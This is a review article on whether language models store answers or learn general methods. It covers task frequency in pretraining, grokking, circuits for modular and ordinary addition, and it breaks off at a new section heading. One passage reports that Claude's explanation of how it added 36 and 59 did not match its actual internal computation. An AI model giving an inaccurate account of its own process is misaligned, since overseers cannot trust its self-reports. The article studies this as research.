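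For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the researchers looked for sentences that mention both names. These made up at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for models trained on one text collection, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. In a closer analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. The scores worked better for some grammatical patterns, with a success rate of up to 86%.

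Influence functions can therefore miss much of the text that taught a model a fact, so an answer's absence from the top documents is weak evidence by itself. But Ruis and colleagues used the same procedure for facts and mathematics, so these errors could explain the contrast only if the procedure missed mathematical answers more often than factual ones. That is possible, because a number such as 21 appears in far more unrelated documents than "Mount Everest" does, but it wouldn't explain why slope formulas ranked so highly.

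In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but none required adding and then multiplying. The test used 200 problems in the missing order, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The larger model, with 152 million weights, learned to solve all 200.

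Another study used a different influence method, which follows the actual changes to the weights during training. Over a full training run, its predictions barely matched what happened when the researchers removed data and retrained. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.86 and 0.99. Rankings of individual pieces of text hardly agreed between runs, with correlations of at most 0.09, but the same kinds of text ranked highly each time. The Command R study's findings about kinds of documents are probably also more reliable than its findings about particular documents.

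Lee and colleagues also removed each kind of arithmetic text while the model was learning. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Without isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, it solved 126. Removing calculations written as code or as ordinary sentences made little difference.

The training text contained no problems of the tested type, so the model must have combined operations in a new way. It evidently needed worked examples to do so, which fits the idea of a learned method. However, the examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to present its answers.

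### Seen and unseen problems in open models

Models with public training data allow a more direct comparison. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on questions from their training data and on questions about later events. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, correctly answered 80% to 83% of the multiple-choice questions on facts it had seen and about 44% of those on later events. Guessing would get 25%. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers dropped any question on later events that one of the models could answer without seeing the choices.

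The difference was far smaller in school mathematics. The table shows accuracy on problems from the training data and on three sets of unseen problems:

| Weights | Last stage of training | Seen problems | Unseen, same collection | Unseen, GSM1K | Unseen, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Fine-tuning | 21.5% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
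| 32 billion | Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 90.1% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

In the last row, the model scored only 2.5 percentage points higher on problems it had seen than on unseen problems from the same collection, so stored answers can't explain most of its success. It scored lower on the other two sets, but those problems may also differ in difficulty.

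Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on unseen problems but did not consistently reduce the advantage on seen ones. Within the same collection, that advantage rose from 3.7 to 5.9 points after reinforcement learning in the smaller model and fell from 4.3 to 2.5 in the larger one.

It makes sense that facts and mathematics differ so much, since a model that knows how to calculate a discount can do so with new prices, but no general method can reveal who won an election held after training ended. However, Ye and colleagues used exact text matching to decide what a model had seen, so some of the "unseen" material may have appeared in the training data in different words.

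*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that exactly match a model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer code passages when names in the code had changed, because each new name breaks up the match. A method applied to new numbers would be hard to trace for the same reason. Exact matching is therefore better at finding remembered answers than remembered methods.

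Even a model that follows a suitable method can be influenced by common phrases. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* compares each token in OLMo 2's written steps with frequencies in its training data. Correct steps followed these frequencies more closely than wrong steps did on ordinary problems, but less closely on versions with unusual numbers or formats. On these versions, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, partly because the arithmetic was harder.

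## Setting task frequency during pretraining

Counting how often things appear in existing training text can't show what their frequency causes, because common things may differ from rare ones in other ways. The number 24, for example, is easier to multiply than the rarer 23. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geography. In the training text of the OLMo 2 models, larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on a logarithmic scale). A model that always chose the country it had read about more often would therefore answer many questions about size correctly without knowing any areas. It would wrongly choose France as larger than Brazil, because the text mentions France about three times as often.

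A correlation can even make extra training examples look harmful when they help. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) built hundreds of random machines that produce strings of symbols by moving among 50 states, and trained small networks to predict the strings. When the machines ran freely, the networks' error on a symbol increased with its number of occurrences up to about 250, then decreased. When the researchers set the number of occurrences themselves, error decreased from the start as the number grew. Machines that rarely produce a symbol also differ in structure from those that produce it often, and this difference had hidden the benefit of extra examples.

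Experimenters can control how often a model sees a task by inventing one that ordinary text doesn't contain, inserting it into the training data at several rates, and training a separate model at each rate. The task is then equally hard at every frequency, and the experimenters know which examples each model has seen. This method measures the effect of frequency directly, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of a document. Each rate requires a new training run, so researchers mostly use small models.

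### Which features a network keeps

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (May 2026) investigated why large models learn some tasks that small ones never do. They began with a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It compresses its input into N numbers, where N is the network's width, and uses them for every task. The correct answer to each task depends on several features of the input, some of which contribute more than others. The utility of a feature is

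utility = (frequency of the task) × (contribution of the feature to the task)

The researchers proved that the network with the lowest average error keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose one task makes up 92% of the training data and another 8%, and that each has four features that contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The features then rank as follows:

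| Rank | Task | Contribution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common | 1 | 0.920 |
| 2 | Common | 1/4 | 0.230 |
| 3 | Common | 1/9 | 0.102 |
| 4 | Rare | 1 | 0.080 |
| 5 | Common | 1/16 | 0.058 |
| 6 | Rare | 1/4 | 0.020 |
| 7 | Rare | 1/9 | 0.009 |
| 8 | Rare | 1/16 | 0.005 |

A network of width 3 learns nothing about the rare task. At width 4 it keeps that task's first feature, which removes about 70% of its error on the task. The error on the rare task doesn't fall further at width 5, but it does at width 6.

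The network of width 3 is large enough to learn most of the rare task. If it trained on that task alone, it would keep three of the four features and remove 96% of the error. When it trains on both tasks, it learns nothing about the rare one because the common task's features reduce its average error more. This would still be true if the rare task's share rose from 1% to 9%. At just over 10%, the rare task's first feature would reduce the average error more than the common task's third, and the network would begin to learn the rare task.

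In experiments with 32 tasks, the networks' errors closely matched these predictions, and training for ten times as long didn't help. The researchers also varied the tasks' complexity, meaning the number of features that contribute substantially. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, because a feature of a rare task could rank above a minor feature of a more common one.

The analysis assumes that tasks have no features in common. If two tasks shared a feature, its utilities for the two tasks would add up, so a rare task could benefit from what the network learned for a common one. For example, all shift ciphers depend on the order of the alphabet, so a model could learn that order from other shifts even if rot-12 almost never appeared.

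### How common tasks erase a rare one

The ranking describes what a network has learned by the end of training, but not how it learns from examples that appear far apart. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the current examples. A step that helps with one task can undo progress on another, which is called gradient interference.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that two tasks compete for. Let θ be the angle by which the neuron has turned away from the common task and toward the rare one. If θ is small and η is the size of a training step, then after G steps on the common task

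θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G × θ₀

With η = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of its progress on the rare task after 10 steps, 13% after 100 and almost none after 500, so it has to start again if the next rare example arrives that late. With two neurons, each can specialize in one task.

A wider network also has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they have little effect on its weights. The researchers proved that

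size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

where δ is the remaining error on the common tasks and λ is the highest utility of any of their features. Reducing that error to a hundredth lowers the limit to a tenth.

To test whether retention matters, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next one, while wide networks kept more of what they learned and built on it. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks.

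### Inserting artificial tasks into real text

The researchers then trained OLMo language models from scratch in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted tasks built from 100 arbitrary tokens, each with a different hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer showed whether the first value was smaller than the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes. In modular addition, the answer was the token for the sum with any hundreds dropped, so values of 70 and 45 give the token for 15.

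Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained the models on half of these pairs and tested them on the other half. The prompts never included the values, so a model had to infer them from the examples. A model that only stored the training pairs and guessed at the others would get about 50% of the unseen comparisons and 1% of the unseen sums right.

The rates ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, the lowest rate gives about 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair.

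Larger models learned from tasks that appeared less often in the training data and did better on unseen pairs. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that successes appeared almost exclusively in the larger models at the higher task frequencies. On modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples showed grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. The researchers present accuracy in color charts without exact figures, so the trend is clearer than the minimum number of examples a model of a given size needs. They varied complexity only in the simple networks, not in the language models.

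They also found evidence of a general method inside a model that had learned the comparison task. A single direction in its early activations represented the order of all 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model gave the answer implied by the new order 96% of the time. A model that had only stored the answer to each pair would not need this ordering.

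To measure interference, the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They calculated the direction in which certain neurons' weights should move to improve the model's performance on the task, and compared it with the direction in which each batch moved them. A similarity of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the model with 1 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.08 when the examples appeared and almost exactly zero on ordinary text. In the model with 20 million weights, the similarity on ordinary text averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch.

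That average is positive, which by itself would mean that ordinary text helped with the task. The variation is a better sign of interference, because it shows that ordinary text kept changing the neurons that the small model needed for comparisons. A separate test gives more direct evidence that retention matters. The researchers inserted the same total number of examples at intervals of 1 to 100 batches, and the models learned less well at long intervals.

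Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can support generalization, since a model has to retain something from each example until it has seen enough to learn the rule. Grokking is consistent with this idea, because the model fits the training pairs before it can solve new ones. The interval test is less specific evidence for it, because a small change in the weights toward the general rule would also have to persist until the next example, even if the model had never stored a single pair.

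### When a general method is too rare to learn

The inserted tasks show that the frequency of a task in pretraining can determine whether a model learns a general method for it. A large model can solve pairs it has never seen if the task appears often enough, but the same model may fail if the task is very rare. Accuracy here depends on frequency, even though the successful model isn't retrieving stored answers.

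A threshold like this could also explain why GPT-4 decoded rot-13 but not rot-2 without written steps, though only if GPT-4 learned each shift separately. If it had learned one method for every shift, examples of all 25 shifts would have helped it learn that method, and it would have needed few examples of rot-2.

Chan and colleagues found a similar threshold with real facts. They trained models with 163 million weights on about a billion tokens of text, some of which consisted of sentences comparing the areas of two countries. At regular points in training, they used a regression to predict each model's choices from the countries' frequency in the text, their order in the question and their true areas. The best predictor changed as training went on:

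| Share of comparison sentences | What best predicted the model's choices |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then order in the question |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then order in the question |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then order, then true area (which began to matter at about step 2,500) |
| 1% | Frequency, then true area (within the first 1,000 steps) |

The models might have memorized the comparisons, so the researchers repeated the experiment at 1% with a fifth of the country pairs left out. True area became about as good a predictor for the missing pairs as for the others. The model had evidently learned something about each country's size that it could use in new comparisons. Comparing countries this way is a general method that depends on stored facts. The researchers ran this check only at 1%, so the model at 0.1% may have relied more on remembered pairs.

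The models never completely lost their preference for familiar countries, even after they learned to compare areas. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the correct answer was also the country that the text mentioned more often. When the researchers chose training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference was much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. This text also differed in subject matter, which may have contributed to the result.

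The same sequence appeared in the OLMo 2 models, which trained on natural text without any added comparisons. The model with 32 billion weights began to use true area after about 400 billion tokens, and the one with 13 billion after about a trillion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never did. At the largest model's first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Those 15 included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so the early preference doesn't reflect partial knowledge of the answers.

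A common rule can also interfere with a rarer one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes ten training runs on data in which a copying rule was common and a rule that overrode it was rare. In all ten, the networks did worse than chance for part of their training. A low score on a rare task may therefore mean that a model is using a common rule where it doesn't apply.

### Starting with abstract data

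Researchers can change what a model learns first, rather than how often a task appears. In *Procedural Pretraining* (January 2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by simple programs before showing them any ordinary text. The sequences contained no facts about the world. Some were correctly matched brackets, such as ([{}]), and others required the model to sort a list, remove duplicates or combine two lists.

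The researchers first tested very small networks on artificial problems. In one problem, a network saw 30 pairs of symbols and then had to identify the partner of a given symbol. Networks first trained on sequences of matched brackets reached 98% accuracy after training on this problem, compared with 11% for networks without the bracket training. Shuffling the symbols within the bracket sequences removed the benefit, so it came from the structure of the sequences. But the same bracket training reduced accuracy on a form of addition from 76% to 36%, so the networks had acquired particular skills rather than a general ability to reason.

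Larger models also benefited when they moved on to ordinary data. Abstract sequences equal to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the main training data were enough to improve next-token prediction. Models that began with abstract data could match the usual result with less of the main data:

| Main training data | Share needed to match ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Web text | 55% |
| Computer code | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 86% |

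The largest model in the study, with 1.3 billion weights, needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code, so it still benefited, but less than the smaller models. The gains on common-sense tests were also small. For example, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

The abstract sequences appeared only in the first stage, but their effect lasted through at least hundreds of millions of tokens of other training, even though gradient interference could have erased it. Perhaps the effect lasted because ordinary text and code use some of the same features, so later training reinforced them. If so, a skill's total frequency would include every task that uses it, and counting only one of those tasks would underestimate how much the model practiced the skill.

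Jiang and colleagues hope that this approach will help separate reasoning from knowledge. To locate the useful structure, they kept the weights from the first stage in only some layers and reset the rest. Keeping the attention layers worked best for code without comments, while keeping the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, worked better for natural language. This supports the idea that different skills can depend on different parts of a network. However, many researchers believe that MLP layers store facts, and here those layers were useful after training on abstract sequences that contained none. The results therefore don't support a simple division into layers for facts and layers for reasoning.

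## Addition: lookup and calculation inside networks

A network can add by storing the answer to every sum it has seen or by learning a method that works on any sum. To find out which, researchers have looked inside networks during addition. They started with very small networks that do only arithmetic, where they could work out almost the whole mechanism, and later searched for similar mechanisms in language models.

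### Solving new sums long after memorizing old ones

The small networks do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit called the modulus. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks with about 400,000 weights on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

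In one case, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it got almost none of the other half right until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master it. A researcher who tested it at step 10,000 would have concluded that it could only memorize. This delayed success is called grokking. It also appeared when researchers inserted modular addition into the training text of language models.

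Grokking took longer when the network trained on less of the table. On a different task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the typical training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long. For one complicated formula, the networks never got beyond memorization in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

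### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. Their network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, but with only one layer. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

The method resembles turning the hand of a clock with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112. To add 100 and 50, the hand turns 100 marks and then 50 more. It passes 0 and stops at 37, which is correct because 150 − 113 = 37. The network represents each number a as an angle, wa, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the angles of the two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry:

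cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching rule gives the sine. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single slow clock would be too imprecise. If each increase of 1 turned the hand by one mark, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 37, which scores 1. The network therefore used five clocks, whose hands turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks for each increase of 1. On these clocks, 38 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five scores count equally, 38 gets a total of about −2 and 37 gets 5.

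Nanda and colleagues checked that the network used this method by removing parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies (the speeds of the clocks) made its errors noticeably worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%, so those other parts had been slightly harmful.

### A general circuit that grows out of sight

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies and measures how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss removes them and measures how well the network can answer its training sums without rotation.

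| Passes through the training data | Loss with only the five frequencies | Loss on training sums without them | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

At first, the network memorizes the answers to its training sums. In the long middle phase, it still fails on new sums, but the rotation circuit (a set of connected components that together carry out a task) is already forming. The network relies mostly on memorized answers for training sums at the start of this phase, and less and less as the phase continues. Its performance on new sums improves suddenly only when it loses its memorized answers.

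Nanda and colleagues attribute this cleanup to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights. Weights stay large only if they reduce the network's errors enough to offset this shrinking. Once the rotation circuit can answer every training sum, the weights that store memorized answers no longer do so, and weight decay removes them.

For much of its training, this network contained both stored answers and a general method, although its test scores gave evidence only of the stored answers. The measures work only in hindsight, because the researchers had to know the finished circuit before they could look for its beginnings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, describes this limitation as typical of such measures. Nobody can yet apply them to a language model whose circuits for a task are unknown.

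### Why the general circuit wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the outcome as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one. Weight decay favors whichever circuit gives the correct answer a high score with the smallest weights. The memorizing circuit needs more weight for each sum it stores, while the general circuit needs the same amount for any number of sums.

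Suppose that storing each answer takes 1 unit of weight and the rotation circuit takes 1,500 units in total. With 1,000 training sums, memorizing takes less weight than the circuit. With 3,000, the circuit takes half as much weight as memorizing, and training gradually shifts the network toward it. In both cases, the network memorizes first because memorizing is quicker to learn.

The researchers tested memorization and the rotation method separately. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but networks that had learned the rotation method did not.

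The theory also predicted that a network that had already learned to add would lose its general method if it continued training on very few sums, because weight decay would again favor memorizing. Nobody had reported this effect before. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then on small parts of it. Below a certain number of sums, accuracy on the sums left out fell from 100% to almost zero. This threshold was the same at different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay penalizes both the memorizing circuit and the general one more heavily.

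Near the threshold, neither circuit should have a clear advantage. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended up with partial success on new sums, including one that settled at 83% accuracy. That is a small share of the runs, but each circuit's efficiency also varied with the random starting weights, which made it hard to get the two equally efficient.

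In this account, the number of different examples matters more than how often each one appears. The network trains on the same sums thousands of times, and this repetition does not by itself favor the general circuit. If the same holds for language models, it is important to count how many different examples of a task the training text contains, as well as how often the task appears. A model would then learn less about the rot-12 cipher from a thousand copies of one message than from a thousand different messages.

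Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step example didn't use any. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly. The theory has a more serious limit for language models, because it assumes a network has only two kinds of circuit available, one that memorizes and one that works on everything. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

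### Wrong answers and the correct rule in one network

In the grokking experiments, the memorized answers were correct, so the general circuit could replace memorization. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, prevented this by giving some training examples random answers, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them.

Their main network had 500 neurons between its input and output and learned addition modulo 97 from half of the table. The researchers corrupted between 0% and 90% of the training answers and studied the 35% case most closely. In that case, without weight decay, the network learned nearly all of the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly all new sums right.

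To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rotation method needs weights that rise and fall in regular waves. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated

periodicity = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)²

where s is the strength of each frequency. The result is 1 if a neuron uses a single frequency and 1/97 if it uses all of them equally. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time:

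| Neurons removed first | Accuracy on new sums | Reproduction of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Least periodic | Stays high | Falls |
| Most periodic | Falls | Stays high |

Each ability survived the damage that destroyed the other, as the separate-routes hypothesis predicts. Without its memorizing neurons, the network matched only about 65% of its training answers, the share that the researchers had left correct.

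Strong weight decay had a similar effect during training. The network gave the true sums instead of the corrupted answers, so it scored about 65% on its training data and 100% on new sums. But when the share of corrupted answers was very high or there were very few examples, the network memorized all its training data and did no better than chance on new sums.

Later work suggests that such a clean division is not typical. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also used arithmetic with corrupted answers and found that networks could recover the rule internally even when about 80% of the answers were wrong. However, the need to reproduce the wrong answers suppressed the rule. Dividing the network into parts could potentially improve its answers to new problems, but memorization and the rule were deeply entangled at the level of individual neurons, and the available tools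 couldn't fully separate them.

In grokking, a network memorizes before it generalizes. Du and colleagues found a different order in their small language models, which built memorized errors on top of a general procedure. Early in training, the models processed examples with wrong answers much like the others, and they memorized the wrong answers only later. Learning therefore doesn't require either order, and a network with separate parts for facts and rules is one of several possible outcomes.

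### Two paths for 36 + 59

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) influenced the answer.

Anthropic researchers found that a language model adds numbers using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other determines its last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's more detailed paper, compares part of this process to a lookup table. One feature becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it favors answers that end in 5.

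Neither path is enough by itself. If one path estimates that the answer is between 91 and 99, and the other finds that the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. If the estimate were ten too low, the model would answer 85. An error of exactly ten would therefore be a sign of this method, though forgetting to carry in the ordinary method could produce the same error.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it, even when the method it describes is valid and the answer is correct.

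Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. The two paths are probably part of how Claude adds, but the method may have missed other parts.

### A bag of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate or memorize, and concluded that the models do something in between. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Most of their detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

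Their main tool was activation patching. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the problems it could solve.

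Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were needed for good performance. Many of them each followed a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron activated for subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many rules each raise its score a little. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, but it required only a 60% overlap between a neuron's behavior and the rule, so some matches may be loose.

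The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more, which supports the idea that the rules work together.

Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. Instead, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This resembles noisy reasoning in that the model has the relevant parts, but their combined support for the correct answer is sometimes too weak. It differs in that there is no series of steps in which one error makes the later steps wrong.

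Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the model's method changed during training, using saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. The rules accumulated gradually, and switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. However, they began at training step 23,000, the first saved version they examined that was good at arithmetic, so a phase of pure memorization could have begun and ended before then.

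### A helix in the activations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that language models add using a version of the clock method. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The position of a number a depends on nine quantities:

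a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. The others go around in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, each unit is a turn of 36°, so the number 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5.

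To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum, then repeated the test with simplified versions of the activations:

| What replaced the activations | Largest increase in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
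| The nine-part helix | 7.21 |
| A general-purpose summary with nine parts | 6.13 |
| A polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect with only nine quantities. Removing it from the activations did about as much harm as removing everything the model had computed about the number. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

The researchers also traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers together. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the values of the most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

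The middle of this process remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use trigonometric rules, as in the small networks, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. They also accept that a model may use the clock method together with other methods. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

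Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the different conclusions don't simply come from different models. Much of the disagreement disappears when the helix is compared with the narrow rules. A neuron that reads only one part of the helix would look like a rule:

| Part of the helix | What it indicates about 95 | What a neuron reading it might respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 2 | It is odd | Odd or even numbers |
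| Repeats every 5 | It is a multiple of 5 | Numbers with a certain remainder after division by 5 |
| Repeats every 10 | It ends in 5 | Numbers with a certain last digit |
| Repeats every 100, or grows steadily | It is close to 100 | Numbers in a certain range |

The two paths in Claude also fit this picture. One path finds the last digit, as the circle that repeats every 10 does, and the other estimates the size of the sum, as the parts that represent size do. But this similarity doesn't prove that Claude has a helix, because a stored table of digit pairs would give the same last digit as a rotation for every sum.

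The two accounts still differ on how the parts are organized. In Nikankin and colleagues' account, many neurons independently promote particular answers. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the model first forms a representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Their evidence for that representation is good, at least in GPT-J, so "a bag of heuristics" probably understates how organized addition is there. But nobody knows how GPT-J builds the helix that represents the sum, and it may well use a collection of narrow rules.

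The studies also differ in scope. The helix describes addition and subtraction well, but it did worse than the general-purpose summary at multiplying a number by 1.5 or dividing it by 5 and dropping the remainder. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that nearly half of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. A model might use something close to a single method for addition and a looser set of rules for multiplication.

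### Procedures made of stored fragments

There are 100 possible pairs of last digits. A model that has stored the result for each pair can give the last digit of any sum, including sums that were not in its training data. If it can also estimate the sum to within four, it can find the exact answer to a problem such as 36 + 59 without having stored it, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart.

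Unlike carrying, a procedure made of fragments can work on every two-digit sum and still fail on longer ones. For 4,726 + 8,139, the last digits are again 6 and 9, but an estimate that is off by only 1% could be wrong by more than 100, and many numbers in that range end in 5. To get the other digits, a model would need more fragments or written steps.

By the definition used for the other experiments, a model that adds this way is reasoning, and a perturbation test would agree. Yet at least one part of the procedure is a lookup. If a researcher disabled the feature for 6 and 9, the model would do worse on 36 + 59 whether it had seen that sum in training or not. Recall and calculation can't come apart here as they did in Doshi and colleagues' network, because the calculation consists partly of recall. (Arithmetic also suffers when researchers edit memorized text out of a model's weights, which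 may have a similar cause.)

Models can answer factual questions the same way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude combined two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model had evidently not retrieved a stored answer to the whole question.

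Fragments also vary in how many sums they cover. Among the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the stored fact 24 + 24 = 48 covers one. The rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 covers 200, and a rule that applies whenever the first number is even covers 5,000. A memorized answer lies at one end of this range, with no clear point at which a fragment becomes part of a method. This favors the continuum hypothesis for addition in language models, although in the small networks, whole answers that contradict the rule can be stored separately.

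Even the widest of these fragments can depend on conventions in the training text. Circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 suit base-10 numbers, but in base 9 the last digit repeats every 9, which may be part of why GPT-4 did so much worse in that base.

GPT-J uses a general method for addition, but Razeghi and colleagues found that it still adds common numbers more accurately than rare ones. It may place rare numbers less precisely on the helix, so that the same calculation starts from less accurate inputs. Comparing how well the helix fits common and rare numbers of similar size would test this directly.

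## A direction in activations that separates recall from reasoning

The circuits that researchers have traced for addition apply only to arithmetic. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in a model's activations that separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall, whatever the subject. They found one and concluded that it also controls how well the model reasons and recalls, though the evidence for this control is much weaker than the evidence for the separation.

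### An arrow between two averages

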